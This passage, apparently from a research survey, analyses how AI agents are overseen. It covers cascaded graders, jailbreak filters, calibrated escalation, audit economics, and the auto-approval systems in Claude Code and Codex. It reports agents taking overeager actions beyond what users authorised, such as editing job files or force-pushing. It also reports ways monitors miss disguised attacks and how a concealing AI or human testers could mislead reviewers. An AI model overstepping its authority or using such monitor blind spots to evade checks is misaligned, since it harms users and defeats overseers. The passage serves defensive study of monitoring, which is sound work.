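The cascade's advantage may partly be chance. Flash alone had a test error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues show the cascade's error only on a graph, where the error bars overlap widely. The curve suggests a reason besides cost to limit calls to the language model, because beyond a certain point, sending it more cases increased the error. The probe was apparently more reliable than the language model on some of the cases where the probe was confident.

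"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The weights suit a service where attacks are rare, but they can hide a high miss rate. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%. When the probe scores such an attack below the lower threshold, the attack never reaches Flash.

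A probe can also fail when the traffic changes. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, where a few harmful words had little effect on the average. The selected probe takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. It was trained only on short prompts, so the improvement came from its design.

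### When the trigger is confidently wrong

StepShield shows the damage an unreliable trigger can do when it is used to decide cases without the grader. Felicia and colleagues used their 847 patterns to classify the steps of a coding agent's run that seemed clearly safe or clearly dangerous. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the rest. The patterns escalated 25.8% of steps to the model, which cut the cost of grading from about 30 cents to 7.7 cents per thousand steps. The escalated share barely changed when the proportion of runs containing misbehaviour rose from 1% to 20%, as the cost formula predicts when most escalations are false alarms.

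The researchers measured accuracy on 216 model-written runs, half of which contained misbehaviour. Among the bad runs that a monitor flagged, they also counted how often the first flag came at the harmful step or within the next three steps.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flagged in time, of the bad runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
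| Patterns, then language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The cascade saved three-quarters of the cost but was far worse than the language model on every measure. The patterns flagged harmless steps outright, without passing them to the language model, which might have cleared them. Because runs averaged 12.7 steps, a false-alarm rate of about 4.5% per step is enough to flag 44% of clean runs if the errors are independent. The patterns' recall overstates how well they worked, since on average they fired five steps before anything bad had happened.

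The size of the gap depends on the test set. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the language model flagged 36.4% of the clean runs and the cascade flagged 25.8%, whereas the cascade had the higher false-alarm rate on the smaller set. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set fairer because the larger one shares its templates with the runs they used to develop the patterns. Neither set contains recordings of real deployments.

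Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a similar weakness in a three-stage jailbreak filter. The filter checks a prompt against text patterns, then uses a classifier based mainly on word frequencies, then a small neural network. The classifier passes a prompt to the neural network when its score, which runs from 0 to 1, is between 0.35 and 0.65. On familiar kinds of attack, only 1.9% of prompts reached the neural network. The full filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.911, against 0.968 for the word-frequency classifier alone. Most of that loss came from adding the text patterns.

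The larger failure was on attacks from five collections that the classifier had not seen in training. The first two stages alone labelled 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72%) harmless. Escalation to the neural network caught 397 of these, so about 60% of all the attacks still got through. When the neural network read every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the attacks, but the reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test.

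The classifier gives almost no weight to words that were not in its training data, so it can score an unfamiliar attack as clearly harmless rather than doubtful. Majhi and colleagues call this "confident miscalibration". Widening the escalation band from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side of the midpoint caught some of the missed attacks, but no moderate band will catch a case that the classifier scores as plainly safe. The operator would find those misses only by checking what the trigger let through, for example with random audits.

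### Uncertainty with a guarantee

These failures raise the question of how confident a grader should be before an operator accepts its verdict. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their graders decide which of two answers people would prefer. The operator chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The procedure then runs as follows:

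1. Collect a calibration set, typically 500 comparisons for which human preferences are known.
2. Have the grader judge each comparison and give a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the grader disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability at least δ.
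5. Lower the threshold step by step and keep the last value before the bound exceeds α.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 comparisons are above the threshold. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16, the observed rate is 8% but the bound is about 11%, so it fails. The margin between the observed rate and the bound allows for luck in the choice of calibration cases. Trying many thresholds requires no further correction if they are tested in a fixed order and testing stops at the first failure.

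The margin matters in practice. Jung and colleagues compared their method with simply choosing the loosest threshold whose observed disagreement was low enough, using a set of summaries and a target of 90% agreement. With GPT-4 as the grader, the simple method reached the target in 47.5% of 1,000 random trials. A cascade calibrated with the upper bound reached it in 90.8%, in line with the guaranteed 90%.

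The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the grader then abstains more often. The researchers found that models overestimate their agreement with people, whether the model states its confidence in words or the operator reads it from the probability of the answer. Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, shows the model a few judgements by one human annotator and asks for its preference. It repeats this for several annotators and averages the probabilities. Confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

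This cut GPT-4's calibration error on one benchmark from 0.217 to 0.095. The error still fell to 0.113 when random labels replaced the annotators' judgements, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

In the full cascade, Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if needed, to GPT-4, each with its own threshold. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the cascade met a target of 80% agreement with people while judging 79.1% of the cases. The two cheaper models judged 88.1% of those. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

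The grader judges fewer cases when the target is higher. The draft of *Trust or Escalate* (2025) submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference reports that coverage falls to 63.2% at a target of 85% and 48.1% at 90%. At the 90% target, about 519,000 of a million comparisons would be left for people to judge or not judged at all. The abstentions were sensible, since human annotators also agreed with one another less on those cases.

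The savings depend on how the operator measures confidence. The cascade cost 21.5% as much as a single GPT-4 call per case with one simulated annotator and a target of 80%, but 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators and a target of 85%.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same population. Jung and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials, with somewhat lower coverage. An attacker who looks for inputs that make the grader confidently wrong would violate the assumption more severely.

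For oversight of rare misbehaviour, agreement is also the wrong quantity to guarantee, since a program that approved everything would score almost perfectly on it. An operator could apply the same kind of bound to the miss rate, but would need a calibration set of known bad outputs that resemble those the trigger will meet in use. Even if a fixed trigger caught every case in the set, the operator would need at least 22 cases to show with 90% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of bad outputs, and 230 to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

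## The case for checking a random sample

An operator who relies on a trigger gets no evidence about the outputs that don't set it off. A third policy is to call the grader at random, with a fixed probability for each output, say 5%. Every output then has some chance of being checked, and the share of bad outputs in the sample estimates their share in all the traffic.

Tax authorities, lenders and insurers face a similar problem because they depend on reports that are expensive to verify. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their models show when a random check works better than a fixed rule.

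### Fixed and random audits

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm whose income only the firm can see. An investor can learn the income through an audit, which is always accurate but costs money. Before the firm knows its income, the two agree on which incomes will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay the investor.

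Without an audit, the payment must be a fixed sum, because if it varied with the firm's reported income, the firm would always claim the income with the smallest payment. With an audit, the firm's payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that sum, or the firm would never ask for an audit. Townsend shows that, under his assumptions about risk and audit costs, the best contract of this kind requires an audit for every income below a cutoff and for none above it. Ordinary loans work roughly this way, since the borrower repays a fixed amount and a costly examination follows only a default.

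The cutoff is a fixed trigger, and it is the best rule only among those that either always audit a given income or never do. In the same paper, Townsend drops that restriction and finds that a random audit can do better. To see why, suppose a firm earns either 40 or 100, and pays the investor 30 after a bad year and 60 after a good one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps 40. A firm that falsely claims a bad year keeps 70 if it isn't audited, but loses everything if an audit exposes the lie.

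If the investor audits every claim of a bad year, a firm that lies gets nothing, which is a stronger deterrent than necessary. If the investor audits a random half of the claims, a firm that lies gets 35 on average, still less than the 40 it gets from honesty. The firm therefore stays honest, and the audits cost half as much. Townsend notes that the timing of government bank audits is also somewhat random.

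*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) gives a more general result for a tax authority that redistributes income and can pay to observe a person's income. In very general circumstances, the authority should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove truthful. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) explains the reward in a related model. The authority can charge more at first and refund the difference after a clean audit. An honest taxpayer pays the same on average, but a liar never gets the refund, so lying becomes less attractive.

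### When random checks deter

The same reasoning gives a general condition for deterrence. Let g be what a system gains from a bad action that nobody checks, P what it loses when a check exposes the action, and q the probability of a check. On average, a bad action brings the system (1 − q)g − qP. This is negative when:

q > g / (g + P)

In the example, the firm gains 30 from an undetected lie and loses 40 from a detected one, so the investor must audit more than 43% of claims to deter lying. If the penalty is nine times the gain, checking more than 10% is enough. OpenAI reviews 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, and a sample of that size would deter only if the penalty were more than 19 times the gain. Anthropic samples 0.2% of some of its traffic, and at that rate the penalty would have to be more than 499 times the gain.

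These figures hold only if every check exposes a bad action. If the grader has recall r, q × r must exceed the threshold. With g = 1 and P = 9, a grader with 90% recall must read more than 11% of outputs, and a grader with recall below 10% could not deter bad actions even by reading every output.

Under the formula, an overseer could set an enormous penalty and almost never check. Border and Sobel trace this idea to work by Becker and Stigler on crime, and rule it out by assuming that the authority cannot take more than a taxpayer's whole wealth. The largest penalty for an AI system is less clear. An operator can end a session or withdraw a model, but this deters only a system that expects the penalty, wants to avoid it and can choose to behave differently. No checking rate would deter a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a request.

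Border and Sobel also assume that the authority can commit to carrying out the audits. If the threat of an audit works, everyone reports honestly, so each audit costs money, finds nothing and requires the authority to pay a refund. The authority would save money by skipping it. An operator whose random checks have found nothing for months has the same reason to cut them. Writing the random draw into the software makes it harder to skip a single check, but someone can still lower the rate.

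### Learning from a few checks

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a use of random checks that doesn't depend on deterrence. As Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes it, a system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The coin might come up heads 0.001% of the time, and when it does, a person reviews the decision, possibly long after the system has acted. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say and uses the prediction as if it were the person's answer.

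If each decision has a random one-in-100,000 chance of being reviewed, a million decisions lead to about ten reviews, so a person could spend an hour on each. The system must not be able to predict which decisions will be reviewed. Otherwise it could learn to behave well only on those.

The predictions govern the other 999,990 decisions, so the predictor is in effect a grader that reads everything. The human reviews show how well it does. Ten reviews would almost never include one of the hundred bad actions in the running example, so the predictor has to learn what people object to from other evidence. According to Arbital, a capable system could do this, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" needs no record of past accidents to know that dropping them is unwelcome. A weaker system might have to consult people regularly.

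Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning system decide when to request feedback. In their simplest setting, an agent chooses repeatedly among several actions to maximize its total reward, which includes rewards it doesn't see. It sees a reward only if it asks to, and each request subtracts a query cost from the total.

If the reward distributions never change, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. A query that isn't worth making now won't be worth making later, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer steps left to use the answer. An operator whose models and users keep changing cannot rely on this argument. And if the checks are meant to deter misbehavior, stopping them removes the deterrent once the system can detect that they have stopped.

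The query cost makes an agent lose much more reward while it learns. This loss is usually measured as *regret*, the difference between the agent's reward and what it would get by always making the best choice. Over n steps, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to n^(1/2) when feedback is free and n^(2/3) when each query has a cost. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the regret is 1,000 with free feedback and 10,000 with a query cost. An agent comparing two nearly equal actions loses little reward when feedback is free, but with a query cost it loses the full cost of the query at every comparison.

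Krueger and colleagues also warn against judging each query by itself. One more observation seldom changes which action looks best, so an agent that considers only the next query stops querying too early. Their alternative estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, then compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing to the current choice. In simulations, this method never quite outperformed the others, but it was more robust to differences in query cost.

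A query is worth making only if the answer could change a decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a test environment in which most states lie on a path the agent must follow, so it should query only the last two, where its choice matters. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which the choice comes early and the agent should query everywhere.

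However, an agent can't always get feedback when it asks for it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate process, the monitor, which determines when the agent sees its reward. The agent can influence the monitor but might not control it. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody objects, but the spill is as bad as it would be with the owner at home. The framework treats the unseen reward as missing rather than zero, because a robot that read it as zero could conclude that spilling water is harmless.

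An agent that learns each situation separately generally needs some chance of seeing the reward for every action in every situation to learn the best behaviour. If a trigger never sends a certain kind of output to the grader, the agent has no chance of seeing the reward for it. Checking a random sample of all outputs gives each one some chance of being graded, however small.

An agent that chooses when to be checked may also end up with no checks at all. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin or a large one, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. In many learning methods, the agent assumes that an untested option is excellent until experience shows otherwise. Such an agent values both coins equally, so it takes the nearer, smaller one and never pushes the button.

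In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never see. The agent may therefore reject the best option. It could also give up too soon on rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a second procedure makes it look for those first. The researchers prove a limit on how much experience the method needs, and it learned faster than an earlier algorithm in about four dozen benchmarks.

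One can also predict the missing rewards from the visible ones, as Christiano's system does. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained neural networks to do this for a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. In some settings, the robot came close to the best possible behaviour even though it never saw certain rewards. In others, wrong predictions led to undesirable behaviour. To address this, they sample several reward models and improve the robot's behaviour against the average of the worst few. These small simulations aren't evidence about coding agents, but they show that a few checks provide little information about unchecked cases that differ from the checked ones.

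### How many checks a rare failure needs

Random checks are a poor way to find rare failures. If a share b of outputs is bad and the operator checks n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad output is:

1 − (1 − b)^n

To make this chance 95%, the operator needs about 3/b checks. The table applies the formula to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs and assumes each check is accurate. Its last column gives the highest failure rate that the operator cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, after finding no failures in the sample.

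| Random checks | Chance of seeing a failure | Highest rate after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

If an operator checks a random sample of 1,000 actions and finds no bad ones, there could still be 3,000 bad actions in a million. In the running example, 30,000 checks would find only about three of the hundred bad actions. To estimate the failure rate with a typical error of 20%, the operator would have to find about 25 failures, which would take about 250,000 checks.

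A grader's mistakes can also make the estimate far too high. At the error rates in the first worked example, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so an operator who counted every flag as a bad action would estimate about 10,000 per million instead of 100. A person or another trusted check has to confirm the flags before anyone uses them to estimate a rate.

The chance of catching a failure also changes when failures are clustered. Suppose the million actions belong to 5,000 runs of 200 actions each, and all the bad ones occur in two runs. Reading 3% of the runs in full still covers 30,000 actions, but the chance of including at least one bad run is only 6%. Sampling single actions would bring the chance back to 95%, but the grader would then lack the context it needs to recognise some misbehaviour.

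Random sampling is more likely to catch repeated misbehavior than a single disastrous act. If an operator checks 5% of a system's actions at random, one bad act has a 5% chance of being checked. If the system does the same thing 59 times, the chance that at least one instance is checked rises to 95%.

### Weighting the sample

The operator can find more failures with the same number of checks by sampling suspicious outputs at a higher rate. The trigger in the earlier example selects 95 of the 100 bad actions and 5% of the acceptable ones, so it marks 50,090 actions as suspicious and leaves 949,910. If the operator checks 15,000 from each group, a suspicious action has a 30% chance of being checked and any other action has a 1.6% chance.

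The failure rate in the sample is then higher than the true rate, because suspicious actions are overrepresented. To correct this, the operator weights each failure by one divided by its chance of selection. A failure from the suspicious group counts as about 3.3 failures, and one from the other group as about 63. On average, the weighted total equals the true number of failures.

| Checks on suspicious actions | Checks on the rest | Bad actions found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total of 100 |
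|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (no weighting) | 28,500 | 3 | 57 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 29 | 23 |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 47 | 32 |

The operator finds more failures by shifting more checks to the suspicious group, but going beyond an even split makes the estimate worse. The few bad actions in the other group then have a tiny chance of being checked, and each one the operator finds raises the estimate by 190. If the operator checked only suspicious actions, the estimate would leave out every failure the trigger missed. That error would be small here, where the trigger misses five, but the operator would get a similarly reassuring estimate if the trigger missed fifty.

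The audit models suggest taking some care over what counts as suspicious, because their audits fall on the claims a liar would want to make. In Border and Sobel's model, the probability of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the authority never audits the highest report. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies people who each want as much of a good as possible. In its model, high claims enter the pool for random audits. An AI system hiding misconduct would try to make its outputs look harmless, so an operator who fears concealment should keep checking a good number of harmless-looking outputs. Extra checks on odd-looking outputs are better suited to catching honest mistakes.

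The probability of a check can also depend on what has happened so far. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* considers taxpayers whose income starts low and may later rise permanently to a high level. The best policy begins random audits only after a taxpayer has reported a low income for longer than a set time. An operator could similarly raise the checking rate as a run gets longer, if long runs give an agent more opportunity to go wrong.

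### Sampling what the trigger passed

A random sample is most useful beside a trigger, because it gives direct evidence of what the trigger misses. The operator checks n of the N outputs that the trigger passed and finds k bad ones. The estimated number of misses is N × k / n, and the trigger's recall follows:

estimated recall = bad outputs selected / (bad outputs selected + estimated misses)

Suppose the operator checks a random 5% of the 949,910 actions that the trigger passed, about 47,500, and every check is accurate. If the trigger missed 50 bad actions, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. If it missed only five, the sample will probably include none. If the operator finds no bad actions in the sample, they can be 95% confident that the trigger missed no more than 58. If they have also confirmed 95 bad actions among those the trigger selected, they can be equally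 confident that the trigger's recall is at least 62%.

The same sample can therefore reveal a bad trigger, but it can't confirm that a trigger is good. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five misses, the operator would have to check about 428,000 of the passed actions, and the trigger would then save little. Planting known bad outputs in the traffic gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate with fewer checks, though the planted cases may not resemble the real ones.

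The sample also reveals the trigger's misses only when the grader recognises them. If the trigger and the grader make the same errors, both will pass the same bad actions, and the trigger will look better than it is. A person reading part of the sample would catch some of these errors, but few people could read 47,500 actions carefully.

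## How the failures differ: two agent-approval systems compared

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both replace the user at the permission prompt with a grader, but they differ in which actions they grade. Auto mode exempts a few kinds of action and grades everything else. Auto-review lets ordinary work run inside the sandbox and grades only requests to leave it.

Both systems are in wide use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app by the end of April.

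### Claude Code auto mode

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first compares it with fixed rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, run immediately. So do commands the user has allowed, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit any code, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, since the user can review and reverse them through version control, the software that records each change to a project's files.

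The remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project folder, go to the classifier. In March 2026 both of its stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the second stage reads the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

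*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) collects 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions. Under auto mode's rules, 2,110 of them would go to the classifier, and all but 59 of those are shell commands. The actions come from only 61 users, so other groups may have a different mix.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into approving an action. It removes the tool output because web pages and files may contain *prompt injections*, planted instructions meant to hijack an AI system. In the company's tests, adding both back made the classifier miss more actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

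Under this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since added selected facts to the classifier's input. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the project's files.

An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, and the instructions it passes on then look like a user's request. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

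After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

*The server-side auto mode classifier gave no verdict (error)* (claudehowto, 2026), a troubleshooting post, collects user reports of classifier failures from September 2026. In these reports, file reads continued but edits and shell commands stopped. Some of the stopped commands were on the user's allow list and should not have needed a verdict under the March design. Retrying didn't help, and several users resumed work by turning auto mode off.

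### Codex Auto-review

Before Codex calls its reviewer, fixed rules determine whether some of the commands that would cross the sandbox boundary are allowed, forbidden or need approval. OpenAI's (2026) account of its own use of Codex includes an example rule that lets the agent view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists requests that reach the reviewer, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, some calls to external tools, and visits to new websites. In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

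The reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it reads the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool output, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also inspect files for missing context, but rarely does. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to influence it.

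When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result indirectly. It must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't allow a user override.

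*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that the reviewer "fails closed", meaning that the requested action does not run if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed verdict. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is unsafe.

### What auto mode's second stage gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for each stage of auto mode in March. It measured false alarms on its employees' real tool calls. It measured misses on synthetic attempts to send private data outside and on real *overeager* actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The bottom row of the table follows from the other two.

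| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| What stage two does to stage one's flags | Clears 95% of the false ones | Releases 11% of the correct ones | Releases 4% of the correct ones |

For every 100 overeager actions, stage one flags 93.4 and the full pipeline blocks 83, so stage two releases 10.4 of the 93.4 flagged actions, or 11%. For the synthetic thefts, stage two releases 39 of the 982 flagged.

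Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed bad action does. Suppose the classifier checks a million actions, 100 of them bad, with the error rates in the first two columns. Stage one alone would block about 85,000 acceptable actions and 93 bad ones. Adding stage two reduces those numbers to about 4,000 and 83. The second stage avoids about 7,800 false blocks for every additional bad action it lets through. If the agent needs ten seconds to retry after each false block, 7,800 retries take about 22 hours, a delay that may be worth accepting to save a production database.

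However, a user could hardly work with the first stage alone. At its false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach its limit of 20 denials after about 235 classified actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

The 17% figure corresponds to nine misses in 52 actions, so it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over repeated runs. Stage two could plausibly release between about 5% and 23% of correct flags. Only the direction of its effect on misses is certain, because stage two can release correct flags but cannot catch what stage one missed.

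Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

### Why the two companies' figures don't rank the systems

OpenAI's main figure is that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The reviewer approves 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox and denies 0.9%, so 99.93% of all actions go ahead. The remaining 0.07% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate, because OpenAI's denominator includes all the actions that stay inside the sandbox and are never reviewed.

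OpenAI measured the 0.9% on requests that users had approved. Users who approve almost everything will sometimes approve a bad action, so some of the denials may have been right, and the 0.9% is not exactly a false-alarm rate.

The published miss rates come from very different tests:

| System | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Synthetic data theft | 5.7% |
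| Auto mode, after later changes | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

All of these figures come from the vendors themselves except Apollo's, which Anthropic published. OpenAI's overeager cases are synthetic, while Anthropic's are real. OpenAI gives no sample sizes. The 0.7% miss rate covers prompt injections that try to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of those misses were not serious.

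The MonitoringBench figure also uses a different unit, the whole run, which OpenAI counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. A reviewer that caught 80% of bad actions would catch 96% of runs with two bad actions, if its errors were independent.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs during a two-week pilot. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

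Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That average includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. If the starting rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the reported changes imply about 8% afterwards, so most of the improvement carried over. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for real traffic, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the retest. (In another test that the company commissioned, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.)

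Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This result mostly reflects how vulnerable the agents themselves are. Without any permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access. Auto-review mode cut that rate by about 69%, although the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

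### Harm in the zone that no grader checks

Both systems let an agent do harm without calling the grader. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel an old job when similar jobs belonged to other people. They then judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

Sometimes the command for cancelling a job was unavailable, so the agent edited the file that listed the jobs. Auto mode allowed the edit because the file was inside the project folder.

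| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | – |
| Actions the classifier read | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The exemption explains only part of the 81% miss rate. If the classifier had read the 51 unsafe edits and missed the same 70.3% of them, it would have blocked about 15, and the overall miss rate would still have been 70%. The researchers warn against comparing either rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They also used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

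Codex leaves more actions unreviewed than auto mode does. It runs file edits inside permitted folders and shell commands that stay in the sandbox without review. Auto mode would classify those shell commands. But Codex's sandbox limits what they can do. A script without network access cannot send a password to a stranger, however well its purpose is disguised. The harm from unreviewed actions in Codex is therefore mostly local, such as deleted or corrupted files.

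In auto mode, a user can find a bad edit by comparing versions of the project before the edit takes effect. If another program acts on the edited file immediately, the user has no time to do this. Codex can export logs of user prompts, approval decisions and the results of actions. At OpenAI, when security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent uses those logs to investigate and sends its analysis to the security team. Actions that set off no alert aren't investigated this way, so finding the bad ones requires checking a random sample of ungraded actions.

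### A first check that misses silently

Auto mode's first stage is a trigger, as defined earlier. If it wrongly passes an action, the action runs. The stage gives no reasons, so the operator has little to inspect afterwards and would need random audits or planted cases to find these misses.

Codex's trigger is less prone to this failure because it doesn't estimate whether an action is dangerous. If the sandbox works, a blocked network request cannot go through unnoticed. Codex can still silently miss a dangerous action if the boundary is badly drawn, as with the blanket "python" rules that some users write. Auto mode suspends such rules, while OpenAI advises users to write narrower ones. An operator can at least find a bad rule by reading the configuration, before a bad action occurs.

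### A second stage that reverses a correct flag

The 11% of correct flags that auto mode releases are a different kind of error, because one part of the system had already caught the action. Anthropic found that in most of the pipeline's misses, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. This explanation presumably applies to the second stage, since the first gives no reasons.

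More reasoning gives the second stage more chances to find something that resembles permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It later instructed the classifier never to approve one category of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

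Codex has a single reviewer, so it has no earlier flag to reverse. The reviewer can still misread consent, because its policy lets it approve risky actions that the user explicitly requested. It may also be easier to persuade, since it reads the agent's messages. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that OpenAI watches for Codex trying to game it.

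In auto mode, the reversals are easy to collect because each one is a disagreement between the stages, but nearly all of them are correct. In the example of a million actions, about 81,000 reversals would include ten bad actions, so a person reading a random hundred would almost certainly find none. A reviewer would do better to start with reversals on force-pushes and mass deletions, where a mistake does the most harm. Codex has no second verdict to compare, so its operator would need a separate audit of approved requests.

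### A second stage that repeats the first one's error

Two stages can also fail on the same action. Anthropic's table does not show how often this happens, because the second stage reads only what the first has flagged. If it read all the overeager actions, its miss rate would be:

10.4% + 6.6% × s

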